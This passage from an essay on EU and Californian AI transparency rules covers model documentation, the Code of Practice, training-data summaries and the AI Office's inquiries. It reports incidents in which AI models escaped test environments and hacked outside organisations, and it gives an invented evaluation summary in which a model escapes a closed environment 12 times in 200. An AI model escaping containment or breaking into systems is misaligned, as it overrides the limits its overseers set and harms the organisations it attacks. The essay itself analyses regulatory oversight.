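- They have exhausted tests and audits based on the data and documentation, or these have proved insufficient.

Suppose an authority runs test applications through the vendor's software and finds that people with a career break rank lower than their experience would suggest. If neither the manual nor the test data explains this, the authority can ask for the code, which might contain a fixed rule that deducts points for career breaks.

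The second condition protects vendors from routine demands, but it works badly when the documents look fine and the code is wrong. An authority that read an accurate description of the invented benefits program would have little reason to ask for the code, so it would probably miss that the two instructions are in the wrong order. The requirements for systems like the vendor's do not apply until December 2027, so it will take time to find out how strictly authorities and courts read the condition.

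### The Code of Practice

In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice that developers can sign to show how they comply with the AI Act. According to the Commission, the chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all general-purpose models, and the chapter on safety and security applies only to the few with systemic risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The Act binds all five companies whether or not they signed.

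The transparency chapter includes a form for documenting a model, with ticks to show who may see each item. IBF Solutions' *Model Documentation Form* is a copy of it. The table groups the form's main fields and adds the safety report, which developers write separately.

| Information | AI Office | National authorities | Firms that build on the model | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release date, type of architecture, inputs and outputs | On request | On request, through the AI Office | Yes | Not required |
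| Permitted uses and licence | On request | On request, through the AI Office | Yes | Not required |
| Type and origin of the training data, and how the developer cleaned it | On request | On request, through the AI Office | Yes | In the training data summary, in less detail |
| How the developer selected the data and checked it for bias | On request | On request, through the AI Office | No | Not required |
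| Design choices and training process | On request | On request, through the AI Office | No | Not required |
| Computing power and energy used | On request | On request, through the AI Office | No | Not required |
| Safety report (systemic risk only) | Yes, by the time of release | Not automatically | No | A summary, under certain conditions |

The AI Office must state why it wants an item of the documentation and may ask only for what is strictly necessary. The hospital's vendor gets its part of the documentation without asking, but that part leaves out the checks for bias, which would probably help the vendor most in explaining a hiring score. Developers must also keep old versions of the documentation for ten years.

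Under the safety chapter, a developer sends the AI Office a report on each model by the time the model is released, or up to 15 working days later if the developer is acting in good faith and sends an interim report. It has to justify its view that the risks are acceptable, describe its tests and attach any reports by outside evaluators. It also has to include at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant test, which makes it harder to show only the answers that look good. The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them.

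The public gets much less, because a developer publishes a summary of the report only "if and insofar as is necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. It may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. The developer makes these judgments itself, and no authority has to approve each removal. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warns that firms may claim secrecy for basic functions of their systems, and the Code does little to prevent this in the public version.

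The safety reports also concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A thorough report on the hospital's model could omit whether the model favours men, so it cannot replace tests of the hiring system or the explanation the applicant is owed.

### The summary of training data

Article 53 requires developers to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of what they trained a model on, and the Commission issued a template for it in July 2025. The developer names the large public datasets it used and describes licensed collections in general terms. It also lists the top 10% of domains from which its crawlers collected text and images, ranked by the amount of content taken.

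Margoni and King doubt that filling in the template discloses many real trade secrets. Public web pages are not secret, and a developer's valuable knowledge lies more in how it selects data, which the template does not ask about. Their argument is mostly convincing, although a rival could learn something from seeing which sites a developer relied on. Their main complaint is that the template leaves developers too much discretion. For example, a novelist may learn that a developer used a licensed collection of books, but not whether it included hers. They would require the public summary to name datasets more exactly and put the precise composition of proprietary datasets in a confidential annex for the authorities.

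### What developers have published so far

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report left out the model's size, the hardware, the computing power used for training and how the company had assembled the data, citing competition and safety. The Code's form covers nearly the same items, so a developer that signs the Code has to give the AI Office details it still withholds from everyone else.

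Leading developers publish a good deal about safety, including the system card in which Anthropic reported reckless actions by Mythos 5. Nobody outside the companies and the Commission can tell how much the confidential reports add to what is public.

The public can at least read the training data summaries. Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reports that several major developers made vague disclosures, while open-source providers such as Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, published detailed ones. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025, so a missing summary is not always a breach.

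Before it had enforcement powers, the Commission depended on developers' goodwill for access to their models. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, OpenAI offered access to a new model, while Anthropic, under pressure to open up Claude Mythos, declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament, saying the invitation came at short notice. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got access to Mythos 5, which can find security holes, three months after Anthropic had released it to selected partners.

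### The inquiries into Anthropic and OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. According to a report carried by Euronext, officials said both companies had told the Commission privately before the incidents became public.

The Commission's first use of its new powers was broader. By late August it had sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). In October it emerged that the Commission was also investigating the two incidents. Anthropic and OpenAI had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests, according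 to the Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Office was asking developers about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open in December or January. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), a spokesperson said only that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies.

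The companies could argue that the Act does not apply. Its text in ETO AGORA, a collection of AI laws, exempts models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", which hardly describes a model a company intends to sell. A second exemption, for research and testing before a model reaches the market, fits better. It does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase refers to planned trials, and neither company planned to attack anyone. This exemption helps less if the model was already on sale. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) describes one of OpenAI's two models as its flagship, Sol. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment.

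The inquiries illustrate how disclosure to a regulator looks from outside. The public knows the topics of the questions and that the first documents were insufficient, but not what was missing from those documents.

### Platform data and California's law

The EU's Digital Services Act gives independent researchers a role that the AI Act does not. Article 40 lets approved researchers study data held by very large online platforms, for instance to find out whether a recommendation system pushes teenagers towards harmful posts. A national authority checks the researchers' independence and data security, then sends the platform a request. If the platform believes access would endanger its security or trade secrets, it must object within 15 days and propose another way of providing the data. The authority then decides. The researchers must publish their results free of charge.

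This procedure is close to the one the Court prescribed in CK's case. A similar right for AI researchers would let someone other than the developer or the AI Office report on a model's behaviour, but it would not guarantee that companies would cooperate. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data, which should hardly have raised trade secret concerns.

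California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on publication. Large developers of the most advanced models must publish a safety framework and a report on each new model. They may redact trade secrets, but must keep the full text for five years and, as far as the need for secrecy allows, describe what kind of information they removed and why. They must also confidentially send the state's emergency services office reports of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries could cover some of the internal work that the AI Act may exempt. Europe could also easily copy the requirement to publish reasons for redactions.

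### Too few people to read the files

Confidential disclosure is useful only if the regulator has competent staff to read the documents. Stan reported in July 2026 that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people, and Fortune (2026) reported that the Office was adding 38. Even if all of them worked on evaluations, there would be only two or three to examine the models of each company that received an information request in August. Those companies' research teams are among the best funded in the world.

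The work is at least concentrated, because only a few companies build the most advanced models. No authority could review every explanation of a credit score. The Commission has also appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 outside experts (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026) and can hire others for particular evaluations. The Code requires developers to use independent evaluators unless they have searched early and found nobody qualified. More money would solve part of the shortage of evaluators, but the same few hundred specialists are in demand everywhere.

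### Keeping the secrets safe

The harm from a leak depends on what leaks. A developer would lose little if a rival learned how much electricity training used. But someone who stole the parameters could run the model without its safeguards, and no court order could undo that.

The European Commission should not take a copy of a model's parameters when it can examine them on the developer's computers. The implementing regulation allows this because it lets the Commission specify the technical means of access. Outside experts must follow security protocols, and the Commission can dismiss those who do not. The Commission says that each member of the Scientific Panel has signed a declaration of confidentiality. Article 78 limits requests to strictly necessary information and requires authorities to delete it when they no longer need it.

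Turning off the developer's logs hides the test questions from the developer, but it also removes the record that would show who had copied something. The Commission could keep its own log, sealed unless a leak occurs, and the developer would have good reason to ask for one.

### Depending on the developers

A regulator can also come to rely too much on the firms it supervises. The developer writes the documentation, runs most of the tests and owns the computers on which outsiders repeat them. Evaluators who want more work from a developer may avoid annoying it. When the Commission appoints an expert, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with the developer over at least the previous 12 months, but a recent contract does not automatically disqualify the expert. Excluding everyone with a recent contract might leave too few experts.

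Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls the power to request information the foundation of the AI Act's enforcement. That power is weak if the Commission can check a company's answers only against its other documents. Employee-level access helps because evaluators can look for what the reports omit. Fortune mentions two other sources that help, interviews with staff and the Commission's new channel for whistleblowers. The regulator should also check that it is testing the model the public uses. The Code's form asks developers for evidence of a model's authenticity, such as a digital fingerprint. A cryptographic commitment could serve the same purpose for a model that stays on the company's computers.

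### Taking the findings on trust

Even if the AI Office were well staffed and independent, the public would have to take its word on whether a model is safe, because they cannot read the developer's report or repeat the tests. They could request the Commission's file under the EU's rules on access to documents, but those rules have an exception for commercial interests, which applies unless an overriding public interest requires disclosure.

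Spina Alì and Yu, in *Artificial Intelligence between Transparency and Secrecy*, propose borrowing solutions from the pharmaceutical sector. Drug companies give the European Medicines Agency far more than they publish, and the agency then publishes its assessment of each approved medicine without commercially confidential details. In 2020 the Court of Justice held that the agency does not have to presume that clinical study reports are confidential, so a company has to show how releasing particular passages would harm it. The AI Office could work in the same way. An invented summary of an evaluation might read:

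> We tested version 3 of the model for six weeks on the developer's premises, with the same access as its safety staff. We tried to get the model to break out of a closed test environment, and it succeeded in 12 of 200 attempts. The developer had reported 1 in 200. We have told the developer to correct its report and to improve its safeguards before the next release. It asked us to remove nine passages from our findings. We removed the six that describe how the model escaped and kept the other three, which contained no secrets.

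A reader still has to trust the AI Office about the six passages, but she knows what it tested and how its result differed from the developer's. A second evaluator with the same access could check that result. The implementing regulation does not require the Commission to publish such a summary, but it lets firms mark business secrets in the Commission's decisions, which suggests that the Commission expects to publish at least some of those decisions.

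Publication matters most when the AI Office finds nothing wrong. A developer that receives a fine can challenge it before the Court of Justice, whose judges can examine the evidence. If the Office wrongly clears a model, the developer has no reason to object, and the public does not know enough to challenge the decision. The Commission has to adopt a formal decision when it closes proceedings without a fine, and it should publish the reasons for that decision as well.
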